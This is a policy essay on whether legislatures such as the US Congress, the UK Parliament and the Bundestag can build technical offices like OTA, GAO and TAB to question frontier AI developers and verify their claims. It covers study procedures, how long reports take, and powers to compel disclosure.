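# Can legislatures build their own technical capacity to scrutinize frontier AI developers?

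## What legislatures' technical offices are, and what scrutiny of an AI developer involves

A legislature's technical office is a staff of scientists, engineers, auditors or researchers who work for a parliament and explain technology to its members. The best known was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress from 1974 until Congress cut off its funding in 1995. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, now has a science and technology team, set up in 2019. The parliaments of Britain, Germany and France and the European Parliament each have a technical office too.

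These offices developed around subjects such as energy, medicine, defense and pollution. Lawmakers now also have to deal with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Questioning those companies about their aims and checking what they say about their models is a different job from explaining how AI works, and it is an open question whether a legislature's own staff could do it.

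### Why a legislature would want its own experts

Lawmakers learn about a technology mostly from people with a stake in it. A ministry knows the faults of a program it runs better than any committee does, and a company knows its product even better, but the ministry wants to keep its funding and the company wants to sell. Even if neither lies, each chooses what to mention, and a member without technical help can't tell what is missing. In Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sees a use for a broker who can "help legislators understand what they're not being told."

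Kosar thinks the problem is worse in Washington than elsewhere, because civil servants in parliamentary systems develop more of the policy, while the US system leaves Congress to write the laws. This argument has some merit, but a parliament that relies on civil servants has its own problem, because those experts work for the ministers it is supposed to scrutinize.

In section 2 of *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the US Congress found that the applications of technology were "large and growing in scale" and increasingly affected society, for good and ill, so lawmakers had to anticipate those effects when they made policy. It also found that neither the agencies that already answered to Congress nor its own existing procedures were designed to supply "adequate and timely information, independently developed" on the subject.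 Congress therefore resolved to find new ways to get unbiased information and to treat that information as one factor in its decisions, especially where it might have to fund, manage or regulate a technology.

All of these findings concern the consequences of technology. Congress wanted to know what a new reactor or drug would do to the country. Section 2 does not address what a company intends or whether it is telling the truth. Scrutinizing AI developers would therefore require more of a legislative office than Congress asked of OTA, though the underlying worry about dependence is the same.

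Demand for advice is clear. By about June 2026, legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 bills on AI that year, Transformer reports, and two members of the US House of Representatives had released a draft law on frontier models of nearly 270 pages. None of the offices described below works for a state legislature, but GAO staff have briefed a legislative committee in Washington State on auditing government use of AI, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). GAO staff also gave Congress technical advice on AI more than 67 times in 2023 and 2024.

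The companies also advise legislators. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million between them, according to Transformer. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's last annual budget (about $45 million in today's money), but it overstates spending on AI because Meta and Google also lobby on many other issues. Members who have no technical help of their own rely on company briefings, which tend to carry messages that suit the company.

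### Assessors, auditors and researchers

A technology assessment is a study, made for lawmakers, of what a technology can do, what effects it may have and what policy options exist. Policy options here are alternative courses of action, presented without a recommendation. In *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman (2020) describe OTA's assessments as multi-disciplinary studies that outside experts reviewed, and that left the trade-offs between values to elected members. A board of six senators and six representatives, with the two parties equally represented in each group, governed OTA. At its peak, OTA had a budget of $22 million and about 140 full-time employees, or a little over 200 people including contractors.

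An audit agency, by contrast, examines an organization that has spent public money, compares what it did with what the law or good management required, and recommends fixes. This is GAO's main work. Its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) does both kinds of work. It published 32 technology assessments and 67 audits between 2019 and early 2025. The team also publishes two-page briefings and papers on technological trends.

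Auditors come closest to having the habits that scrutiny of a developer would need, because they are used to checking what officials tell them. But they mostly audit federal agencies. The technology assessments examine technologies rather than firms. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Williams Brown, 2026), Senate testimony by the acting head of GAO, lists the agency's assessments since 2019. Several deal with generative AI, including its training methods, commercial development and environmental effects, but no title on the list names a company.

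A research service answers members' questions, usually from existing research. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) does this for the US Congress on every subject from taxation to defense. It produced 75,000 custom responses and about 1,000 new reports in fiscal year 2024, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an issue of First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress. Congress appropriated $136.1 million for CRS for fiscal year 2026, according to CRS's *Legislative Branch* (2026). About 596 people work there, though this figure comes from the website Citizen Portal's automated summary of a June 2026 hearing and may be unreliable.

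CRS can reach almost every office in Congress, which OTA never could. Its weakness for scrutinizing AI developers is its reticence, because a committee that wants to know whether a company's claim is false needs someone willing to say so. A 2004 memorandum required staff to be neutral when they spoke in public. First Branch Forecast quotes Kosar, a former CRS analyst, who recalls a period when managers told analysts not to end a report with a section called "conclusion."

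The European offices don't all fit neatly into one of these types. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) does technology assessment but calls itself a research and knowledge exchange service in *What we do*. It mainly serves select committees, the cross-party groups that examine the work of government. According to POST's *Editorial policy*, its authors interview people from universities, industry, government and charities and may send drafts to outside experts, but the authors and the head of the office decide what goes in. POST had its first director in 1989, according to the encyclopedia article *Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*. Until both Houses made the office permanent in 2000, it relied on donations from outside bodies such as the Royal Society, and this reliance always slightly compromised its appearance of independence.

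Three more offices belong to the same European network, EPTA, whose *Organisational rules* list its members. TAB, the German Bundestag's office of technology assessment, published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament has a unit for Scientific and Technological Options Assessment (STOA). Any member may propose a project to the panel that runs it, according to STOA's *History and mission*. France's office, OPECST, advises both the National Assembly and the Senate, according to TAB's *EPTA Directors' Meeting in Angers, France*.

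| Body | Founded | Staff and budget, where known | Answers to | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (US) | 1972 by law; at work 1974–1995 | About 140 full-time staff and $22 million a year at its peak | OTA Board | Technology assessments with policy options |
| STAA (US) | 2019 | 166 staff at the end of fiscal 2024; paid from GAO's appropriation ($811.9 million for all of GAO, fiscal 2026) | The Comptroller General, who heads GAO | Technology assessments and audits |
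| CRS (US) | 1914; present form 1970 | About 596 staff (June 2026); $136.1 million (fiscal 2026) | Congress, through the Library of Congress | Answers to members' questions; reports |
| POST (UK) | 1989; permanent since 2000 | Parliament has been its only funder since 2000 | Both Houses of Parliament | Short research briefings |
| German TAB | 1990 | — | The Bundestag | Technology assessments |
| STOA (EU) | European Parliament adopted the founding report in 1985 | — | STOA Panel | Assessment and foresight studies; events |
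| OPECST (France) | 1983 | — | National Assembly and Senate | Studies of scientific and technological choices |

The American totals overstate technical capacity, since most CRS staff do not work on technology. STAA, GAO's science team, grew from 49 people in 2019 to 166 in 2024, and in March 2025 GAO expected it to reach 175 by that autumn if Congress provided the money. But GAO as a whole has been shrinking. Williams Brown put its staff at the equivalent of 3,556 full-time employees in fiscal 2025 and 3,353 in 2026, and her 2027 request of $860.1 million would pay for 3,210. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $611.9 million for GAO, about a quarter less than the 2026 level. A cut that size would probably affect STAA too.

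The 166 staff include microbiologists, materials chemists and aerospace engineers, so not all of them are AI specialists. The group most relevant to AI is probably STAA's Innovation Lab, which had 15 staff in early 2025, eight of them data scientists. It builds software for GAO's auditors and has run a generative AI prototype on GAO's own machines. A separate GAO center for cybersecurity had 38 employees and a secure high-performance computing system.

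### Two different tasks

Scrutiny of a frontier developer involves two jobs that are easily confused. One is to question what the company is trying to build and why. A committee might ask whether the company wants a system that can replace its own researchers, and what it would have to see before it stopped. Testing a model cannot verify the answers, because they are statements of intention. But the committee can compare them with what the company tells investors, how it divides its computing budget and what targets it sets for its staff. It can also ask again a year later and see whether the answers have changed.

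The main reason to question developers is timing. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and once it exists the company has already made the decisions a legislature might have wanted to influence. Congress reasoned similarly in 1972, when it made providing "early indications" of a technology's effects the basic function of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

The other job is verification, which means checking whether a developer's claim is true without relying on the developer's word. Suppose a company says its new model will refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon. This is a claim about how software behaves, so someone with the right skills and enough access to the model can gather evidence for or against it.

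Questioning a company's objectives and verifying its claims are separate jobs. A company might describe its models honestly while pursuing an aim that most legislators would reject, or it might have an unobjectionable aim but exaggerate how safe its product is. The two jobs also call for different people. Somebody who understands budgets, corporate incentives and the general direction of AI research can prepare good questions about objectives. STAA already does similar work on other subjects. In the summer of 2024, its experts drafted questions for a committee chair's hearing on high-risk life sciences research. Verification needs specialists, and pay is an obstacle to hiring them. Kosar concedes that legislative offices won't get people at the cutting edge of AI, though he thinks they can hire people who know far more than the average legislator. That is probably enough for asking about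 objectives, but whether it is enough for verification depends on how deep the checking has to go.

### How deep a check can go

The shallowest check is to judge the published evidence. For the claim about biological weapons, staff would read the company's account of its tests alongside any outside studies and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They would look at how many questions the testers put to the model, whether the testers tried to trick it, and whether they tested the version now on sale. CRS and POST mostly work from this sort of evidence, which has the great advantage of requiring nobody's permission. A careful reader can show that a conclusion doesn't follow but can't show that the company's numbers are right, so this check falls short of verification in the strict sense unless outsiders produced the evidence. Interviews with company staff don't change that, since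 they only add more claims from the company.

Staff can go further by inspecting internal documents such as test records, incident logs, and messages between engineers and managers. They may find that the company ran ten tests and published the three that went well, or that its own experts objected to the public wording. These records still come from the company, but they usually weren't written to persuade a committee, so they are better evidence than a press release. They are also hard to get. The 1972 Act required executive departments to give OTA information on request, but a private developer may refuse unless the legislature has and uses a power to compel disclosure.

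The deepest check is to run tests. For a 2023 audit, GAO staff bought 12 prenatal supplements and had an accredited laboratory measure the nutrients in them, so the auditors did not have to rely on what the manufacturers told them. Eleven of the 12 did not fully match their labels. The work took less than nine months and led GAO to recommend that Congress consider giving the Food and Drug Administration more authority.

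OTA could not have done such a job in its own laboratory, because its founding Act barred it from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, although it could sign contracts with outside organizations. Some governments have set up bodies to test AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but these answer to the executive. A legislature that relies on them has to take the executive's word instead of the company's.

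The supplements were also easier to test than an AI model would be. A label states a quantity that a laboratory knows how to measure, while "this model is safe" could mean many things. Anyone can buy supplements, and GAO could also buy a subscription to a public chatbot, but it couldn't buy a model that a developer uses only inside the company. Model access means what a tester may use, from the public product up to internal models, training records and staff. The developer usually decides how much of it to grant.

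## How a request becomes a report, and how long it takes

A legislature's staff can check a developer only after someone asks them to, and the report may take a year or more. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) developed a procedure that later offices used as a model. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984) describes it in detail. Warner, an opponent of OTA, wrote the paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and argued that politics had crept into OTA's work. But his description of the procedure is probably reliable, because he drew it largely from an article by an OTA insider and interviews with OTA officials.

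### Getting a study approved

Under the 1972 Act, assessments could be started by chairs of U.S. congressional committees, the OTA Board or OTA's director, who had to consult the Board. A chair could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. Ordinary members could not start an assessment, but in practice any member could ask for something smaller, such as a workshop, a briefing or a background paper.

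Many requests began inside OTA. Its staff kept in touch with committee staff and suggested subjects, and a committee that liked one would then request it. A Senate aide told Warner that OTA was continually lobbying legislators to ask for studies. A committee can hardly ask for a study of a development it has never heard of, in frontier AI or any other field, so such suggestions are useful even if they can look self-serving.

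An internal OTA group screened each proposal. It considered how much interest Congress had in the subject, who would use the report, who had a stake in the answer and who might sit on the study's advisory panel. The OTA Board then asked whether the technology would have a marked, imminent and possibly irreversible effect, whether lawmakers had real choices to make about it, and whether OTA could add anything new. The Board met about four times a year, so a proposal that just missed one meeting might wait three months for the next. Meetings usually lasted less than an hour, and the Board tended to approve the director's proposals by acclamation, because OTA staff had already settled the difficulties with members' aides.

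The director could spend up to $30,000 without asking the Board. This made small jobs quicker but carried some risk. OTA spent $29,700 on a 1984 background paper about missile defense that the Board never approved, and the paper caused a long dispute.

### From the project team to publication

Warner lists 15 stages, from the first talks with committee staff to closing the project. The core team was typically a full-time project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, so outside contractors did much of the research. OTA chose some of them by formal competition and others informally or without competition. Grunwald (2026), who heads the German parliament's technology office, considers this division of work sensible. He notes in *Science Advice to Parliaments* that OTA left gathering information and the first analysis to contractors, often universities, so that its own staff could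 concentrate on combining the results and judging what they meant for Congress. The arrangement requires staff who know enough to notice when a contractor is wrong.

Every major assessment also had an advisory panel of 12 to 20 scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labor and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times to criticize the work in progress and the final report.

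The draft then went out for review to the panel, the government agencies concerned, companies and groups with a stake in the subject, and independent experts. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might comment. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, but the director still saw the main objections, because the final draft came with a memo listing them and OTA's replies. If he approved the report, he sent it and the memo to the Board, which normally took about two weeks.

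OTA then released the report to Congress, the press and the public. The Act let the Board withhold material for the same reasons federal agencies may refuse a freedom of information request. Those reasons include trade secrets, which would matter a great deal in a study of an AI company.

A full OTA assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost $500,000 on average, or around $1.5 million at today's prices. OTA finished 15 to 20 a year. On those figures, assessments used roughly half to two-thirds of its 1984 budget of $14.84 million.

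### What the panels were for, and what they cost

OTA relied on the panels for balance. A union official would notice if a draft ignored job losses, and a manufacturer would notice if it got production costs wrong. Because the staff wrote the report, the panelists did not have to agree with one another and only had to point out omissions and errors. Taking part would also make it harder for a group to complain later that OTA had never heard its case.

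Policy options similarly gave politicians in both parties something they could use. If OTA had recommended a ban on some technology, members who opposed the ban would have had a reason to dismiss the whole report.

All this depends on choosing the panel fairly, and OTA chose its own panels. Warner complained that critics of missile defense dominated one OTA workshop in 1984. He had an interest in saying so, but a rule requiring balanced panels can't settle what counts as balance when most experts on a subject lean one way.

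The process also takes time. Twenty busy people have to agree on three meeting dates, and the staff need something worth showing them at each meeting. Up to a hundred reviewers have to read a book-length draft, and then someone has to respond to their comments. Warner doesn't break down the one to two years, but the Board's final review accounts for only about two weeks, so removing the politicians from the process would not have made the reports much faster.

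A panel scrutinizing an AI developer would have difficulty settling facts that only one side can observe. Panels are much better at exposing disagreements about consequences and values. If a company's representative says that a model refuses dangerous requests and a critic says that it often doesn't, a test might resolve the dispute, but another meeting won't. The company's representatives would also see the draft report before the committee did, which is reasonable if the aim is to catch errors but awkward if the report is meant to prepare the committee to question them.

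### How the other offices do it

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) often starts technology assessments on its own initiative, so that one study can serve several committees. GAO aimed its 2023 assessment of fusion energy at four committees and eight individual members. Most of its audits, by contrast, come from requests or legal mandates, which take priority over work that GAO chooses for itself.

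Once GAO has decided on an assessment, its chief scientist or chief technologist assembles a team, which schedules data collection, drafting and review. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an older overview by the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, lists a target of publication within 12 months of the start. GAO has since made some assessments shorter to issue them faster, including one on how companies develop generative AI.

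Federal agencies and outside experts review each draft. GAO tries to balance the experts among industry, universities, government and non-profit groups. It also has a standing group of 23 advisers, the Polaris Council, which meets three times a year. On the council's advice, GAO made its policy options more specific and began naming the policymakers who could carry them out. An assessment of regenerative medicine had 11 options, including giving small companies better access to experts on regulation.

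The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has a lighter procedure. Its authors and its head choose the subjects, sometimes after consulting colleagues in Parliament or the POST Board. They consider parliamentary business, questions from members, new research and the authors' availability. No committee has to vote, so POST can begin as soon as somebody is free. Its editorial policy sets no standard time for completing a briefing. POST does not normally update briefings after publication, which is a drawback with a subject like AI.

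In Germany, politicians are involved at almost every step. Any Bundestag committee or party group may propose a study. The German TAB, the parliament's technology office, comments on its feasibility, and a small group of members called rapporteurs then selects subjects by consensus and submits them to the research committee for a decision, according to the TAB's *Working method*. The rapporteurs' group has one member from each party group on the committee and usually meets monthly, according to the TAB's *The Rapporteurs group TA*. It prepares the decisions to start a study, award contracts to outside experts and approve the final report.

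Contracts add further delay. The German TAB must draft a call for tenders, evaluate the offers and propose a winner, and the Bundestag must then approve the money, according to TAB's *Announcements for expert opinions (only in German)*. At the end, the rapporteurs comment on the report and recommend whether to publish it as an official Bundestag paper.

Consensus makes it hard for a party to disown a study that its own rapporteur helped to choose and approve, but it probably also lets one reluctant party delay or block a subject. The rule at the next stage seems to have been looser, at least in the past. EPTA gives the threshold for accepting a proposal as one-third of the committee's members.

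The German office does not advertise a typical duration for its full studies. A newer product, a "resilience check" of how infrastructure would cope with a crisis, takes nine months, according to *Parliamentary technology assessment with extended foresight process*, a project page from IZT, one of the institutes that help to run the office. In 2023 the office completed eight projects and published five reports totaling 1,000 pages, so its reports are about as long as OTA's were.

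### Shorter formats and what they leave out

Legislators objected to the length of OTA's studies from the start. They complained under its first director that it produced too many short analyses, and under its second that it spent its time on long-range studies and neglected what committees needed.

GAO now offers products with different turnaround times. Its Science & Tech Spotlights are two-page summaries that usually take about three months to produce. By February 2025 it had issued 53, including five on AI. A Spotlight explains how a technology works, how mature it is and what questions it raises for policymakers. The March 2024 Spotlight on deepfakes warns that detection tools have limited success outside the laboratory and that labelling a video as fake may not stop people from sharing it. A Spotlight is useful to a member who has ten minutes, but two pages leave no room to lay out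 conflicting evidence or work through policy options, so the reader has to take the conclusions largely on trust.

GAO can also produce a report in three months from a single meeting of experts, as it did on a proposed academy for training federal technologists. Its staff have twice prepared testimony on AI in about a month. Informal consultations are the fastest. In July 2024 GAO experts commented on a draft AI bill for a committee chair in less than 24 hours, and that year its science team gave more than 90 consultations across all subjects.

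Nobody can organize an outside review in 24 hours, so the adviser has to rely on what he or she already knows. Because the advice is informal, other experts may never get the chance to correct it. That is acceptable for a question about the wording of a bill, but it would be riskier for an accusation that a company had misled the public.

The UK's POSTnotes and the German office's ten-page topic profiles fall between these extremes. For the 2023 profiles, the German team began with 36 sketches and picked ten subjects, according to the office's annual report. Such papers help members decide what to examine more closely, but they are less useful as a check on a developer because they rely mainly on published evidence.

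### The ChatGPT study

The German office's study of ChatGPT shows how fast a parliamentary office can work under a tight deadline. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. The Bundestag's research committee commissioned the study on 10 February 2023 and wanted it within two months, according to the German TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). The German TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2024) records that the committee published the result on 21 April and held a public session with experts five days later.

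The study appeared less than five months after the launch. The committee took slightly more than ten weeks to order it formally, and the work took another ten weeks, so a faster report could have cut the wait by about half at most.

Albrecht (2023) reports in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* that he had no time to commission outside experts, normally a core part of a German study. He searched the literature, went to public events about ChatGPT and held two online workshops with other technology assessors, the first of them nine days before the committee's formal order. Few academic papers on ChatGPT's social effects existed yet, so he relied more than usual on social networks and online media. He prioritized collecting a lot of knowledge quickly over waiting for firm evidence.

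He stopped collecting on 24 March, with a few exceptions. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable model, ten days earlier but had published no technical details about it. His table of leading models has question marks for GPT-4's size, number of layers and training data.

The finished paper has about 90 pages before the bibliography. It covers how the models work, what they could and couldn't do, and possible uses in schools, medicine, journalism and law. Albrecht mostly left out policy options because the subject was too new and changing too fast, and offered questions for further study instead. The office saved time by dropping the commissioned reports and most of the policy options, the two parts of an assessment that members can't easily get from news coverage.

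The office still considered the study a success, and I see no reason to doubt that the committee was better prepared because of it.

This was one reason the German TAB introduced TA-Kompakt, a short format for urgent subjects, according to its review of 2023. A second short study, on nuclear fusion, began that December and was due in March 2024.

Some of Albrecht's findings soon became outdated. He reported that ChatGPT was weak at arithmetic and logic, citing its answer that ten kilograms of iron are heavier than ten kilograms of feathers. His report was correct at the time, and he called the findings provisional, but AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics. A member who still relied on that chapter would badly underestimate current systems.

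His chapter on the companies is less outdated. Five firms had built the 24 best-known generative models, and universities were falling behind because they lacked the data, computing power and staff. Some experts doubted that sales could recoup the huge investments, and suspected that the companies wanted technological dominance or publicity for their cloud services. A committee could still usefully ask a developer about its reasons for investing.

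### Setting these durations against AI

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test for AI models, show how quickly a finding can become outdated. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

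Suppose a committee had asked for a study of such abilities on 31 March 2026, and work had begun at once.

| Format | Time needed | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| OTA assessment | One to two years | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| GAO technology assessment | Up to 12 months (older target) | By March 2027 |
| German TAB resilience check | Nine months | December 2026 |
| GAO Spotlight | About three months | June 2026 |
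| German TAB study at the pace of the ChatGPT paper | Ten weeks | June 2026 |
| GAO consultation | 24 hours at the fastest | 1 April 2026 |

The three slowest formats would have arrived after the scores had changed greatly. The Spotlight and the quick German study would have come out in time. Working faster helps, but a score printed in June is out of date by the end of the year, so a member who took either of them to a hearing in late November might have wrongly told the witnesses that their models could barely do the test.

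Information about test methods stays useful longer than scores do. Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard one. A report that explained why the setup matters, and told members to ask which one a company had used, would remain useful after both scores were out of date. Methods also become outdated eventually, since a test that every model passes can no longer be used to compare them.

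GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a framework for judging how well the United States competes in AI. Analysts follow four steps, from choosing the outcomes that matter to drawing up policy options, and can repeat them with new data. The framework compares countries, but a similar one for comparing developers' safety claims seems feasible.

Incentives also change slowly. A company that needs to recover an enormous investment will face the same pressure to release its next model whether the current one scores 1% or 79%. Gaps in the law last until legislators close them, and legislators will know when they have done so. Albrecht's description of the European Union's AI Act as a plan became outdated when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, but members of the European Parliament didn't need a technical office to know that.

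Many studies mix findings that last with findings that soon go out of date. GAO's science team began an assessment of AI in cybersecurity in May 2026, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, and listed it for completion the same year. Its findings on how AI has changed what attackers can do may need revising within months, while its findings on which policy options might help should hold for longer. GAO, which already offers both reports and briefings, should probably put the lasting findings in the full report and have staff brief members on the latest results just before a hearing.

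### Whether AI can speed up the offices

GAO hopes to use AI to work faster. According to GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), issued in August, the agency is piloting tools to speed up its analysis, find patterns in data and automate routine tasks. Its Innovation Lab had already built a prototype that finds and summarizes the passages in legislation that require work from GAO.

GAO requires a person to review any AI-generated content before staff use it in their work for Congress. Staff must also be able to trace the content to a source and must disclose it. GAO also says that AI can't replace site visits and first-hand evidence. POST staff sometimes use AI to find information or polish drafts, but people research, write and review everything POST publishes.

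GAO reports no measured gain from its AI tools so far. It still has to develop ways of tracking their costs and benefits, and it plans to have measures of their results before it updates the strategy in 2027. It rates its progress as "developing" in four areas and "foundational", the lowest grade, in data and infrastructure.

Any gain from AI would probably come in searching literature, analyzing data and drafting. AI won't make the German rapporteurs meet more often or an advisory panel easier to schedule, and it would not have made the committee order the ChatGPT study sooner. Using a developer's model to help investigate that developer is also awkward, particularly if staff have to give it confidential documents. GAO plans to write protections for its data into contracts with AI suppliers, and it has tested one system on its own machines, which would keep such documents from the supplier.

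## What a legislature can make a private developer disclose

Most legislative technical offices can only ask a developer for information, and if it refuses, even a generous deadline doesn't help. Committees and audit agencies can sometimes compel disclosure, but lawmakers wrote many of these powers for government agencies and their contractors, and those powers apply to a private AI company only in certain circumstances.

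### The subpoena power that OTA never used

In section 4(d) of the 1972 Act, the U.S. Congress let the OTA Board issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. The section did not limit subpoenas to public officials, so the Board could have summoned a manufacturer. Issuing a subpoena required a majority vote, and each party held six of the twelve voting seats, so neither could issue one alone. A December 1972 CRS summary described the Board as having all the powers of a congressional committee.

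Section 6(d) of the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 required only executive agencies to answer staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). If a company refused to help an analyst, the analyst would have had to convince seven politicians on OTA's Board to subpoena it. OTA could also inspect its own contractors' books, but only for auditing.

The Board never used its subpoena power, according to Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interview about OTA. The interviewee explains that many Board members in the 1980s already chaired standing committees with their own subpoena power, so a chair who wanted a company's papers had little reason to go through OTA. OTA probably also held back because it needed companies to join its panels and review its drafts, and a company that had just received a subpoena might not have wanted to help with the next study.

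Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 but never repealed the Act that created it. The subpoena power of OTA's Board still appears in the U.S. Code's *Technology Assessment Board* (2000), and the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* described it in 2020 as still in effect. Congress could therefore make the power usable again by funding the office and appointing a new Board. OTA's staff would still have to ask the members of Congress on the Board for each subpoena.

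### What GAO can demand, and from whom

GAO's staff have stronger rights to information than OTA's had, but mostly against the government. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires every federal agency to give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the information he or she requires about its activities and spending. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can write to its head, who has 20 days to describe the record and explain the refusal. GAO may then report the matter to the President and Congress, among others. Twenty days after that report, it can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can punish disobedience of its order as contempt. In 2017 Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue, but House members have since proposed limiting it.

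Under *Public Law 96-226* (U.S. Congress, 1980), GAO can also subpoena contractors, subcontractors and other private parties, but only for records to which it already has a right of access "by law or by agreement." A federal contractor may have accepted such a right in its contract, or another statute may impose one. If a developer has taken no federal money and no other law gives GAO access, GAO cannot subpoena its records, however important they might be.

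GAO's general duty to evaluate programs has a similar limit, because it covers only programs and activities that the government carries out. A committee with jurisdiction can require GAO to evaluate whether the Defense Department tested a model properly before buying it, but not whether a company is telling the truth about its next model, unless a federal program depends on the answer.

Several frontier developers sell to the government, which gives GAO a way to scrutinize them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, using 44 contracts and other agreements and interviews with the officials who supported the purchases. The officials reported trouble protecting government data, testing systems early and evaluating them continuously. GAO told the agencies to collect lessons from each purchase, which could include contract terms on testing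 and data rights.

This sort of audit can establish what the government asked a supplier to prove and whether anyone checked. It is much less likely to give auditors access to records of how the supplier trained its model, and it probably won't give them access to a board paper about what the supplier hopes to build in two years. If agencies wrote rights to test results into their contracts, GAO could ask the agencies for those results. But a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sell, and its most advanced model may not be for sale at all.

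### What eight developers told GAO

GAO had to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation when it studied how they build generative AI. For its October 2024 assessment, which two senators had requested, GAO interviewed representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. It selected them from the leading companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. GAO staff also read white papers and model cards (documents that describe a model and its limitations).

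All eight developers gave interviews and were fairly forthcoming about their procedures. They described standard tests of ability, review teams with varied expertise, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Several said they tested for dangerous abilities involving chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and autonomous replication (a model copying itself without human help). Developers also acknowledged that their models could give false or biased answers and that users could get around the safeguards.

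GAO did not evaluate whether any of these practices worked. One of the outside experts GAO spoke to said that a developer might not use the review teams on all of its models, which a reader of the companies' descriptions could easily miss. But GAO would have needed a company's internal records to determine how often that company skips the review.

The companies were much less open about training data. They disclosed no details beyond those in their public documents, and many said only that the data included publicly available material from the internet. They didn't reveal how much of the data was copyrighted or how they selected and cleaned it to comply with their own privacy and safety policies, and they maintained that it was proprietary. GAO concluded that it could not evaluate those selection and cleaning processes. One expert thought transparency about training data had worsened over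 time.

The report also rarely names the company behind a statement, attributing most claims to "one developer," "several" or "commercial developers." Anonymity may have made the interviews more candid, but a senator preparing to question Meta can't tell which reassurances came from Meta, or ask a year later whether Meta has kept to them.

GAO met the same obstacle in its April 2025 assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects. It found that companies generally did not report details of the energy and water their models used. Most available estimates covered the electricity used to train a model and the resulting carbon emissions, and few covered water use. On human effects, such as unsafe outputs, GAO warned that definitive statements were hard to make because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose some key technical information.

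One of GAO's policy options was to improve data collection. Developers could report model details, the equipment they used, and their energy and water use. GAO suggested encouraging industry to share this information but noted that companies might not want to release what they considered proprietary. It also pointed out that once a company builds generative AI into its other products, even the company may struggle to separate the electricity the AI uses from the rest, a difficulty that no legal power would remove.

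When GAO studied the government's own use of AI, it could start from lists that the government had required agencies to produce. For a July 2025 report on generative AI in federal agencies, it selected 12 agencies and reviewed the lists of AI uses that 11 of them had submitted. The twelfth, the Defense Department, was exempt. GAO had no comparable list of what the eight developers were running inside their companies.

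### An energy law that reached private companies

Congress has given GAO much more power over private industry before. In 1975 it let the Comptroller General conduct "verification examinations" of energy companies, inspecting their books to judge whether the information they had supplied was accurate, reliable and adequate. The U.S. Code's *Verification examinations* (2021) lets GAO examine a company that has to report energy information to certain federal agencies. GAO may also examine an energy producer that gave information voluntarily, if a federal agency has used it in its work. GAO must carry out an examination if a congressional committee responsible for energy asks for one.

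The U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of Comptroller General* (2021) lets GAO subpoena witnesses and records, require written answers under oath, and enter business premises at reasonable times. Its staff may also copy documents and take samples from a company's stocks of fuel. When a committee requests the examination, GAO reports its findings directly to that committee.

Because GAO was planning to review a gas pipeline project, a director of the Northwest Alaskan Pipeline asked in 1978 how far the agency's examinations could go, according to GAO's *Verification Examination Process for Energy-Related Information* (1978). The examination powers still appear in a recent edition of the U.S. Code, under *Powers and duties of Comptroller General*. Congress has also let GAO go beyond the government's own files on subjects other than energy. The Social Security Administration's *Issuance of Subpenas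 by Comptroller General* sets out a power to subpoena any person for records relevant to programs under the Social Security Act.

A similar law for frontier AI would be useful because it would give Congress findings about a particular company's claims that didn't rest on the company's own summary. For example, a developer might tell a federal agency that its model failed to give meaningful help with a biological weapon in 500 trials. GAO could then inspect the developer's logs to see whether there had been 500 trials or 5,000, whether the testers had used the version that went on sale, and who had decided what counted as meaningful help.

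The provision on voluntary information would be especially valuable because American developers give federal testers much of their information by choice. But companies might volunteer less if they know auditors may check it, so the law would work better if it also required a minimum level of reporting.

The analogy with auditing is limited because an auditor can measure the oil in a tank and compare it with the ledger, whereas test logs can't prove that a test was good. The logs can prove that a developer misreported its results, but judging the test itself takes people who know how such tests go wrong.

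### What committees can compel

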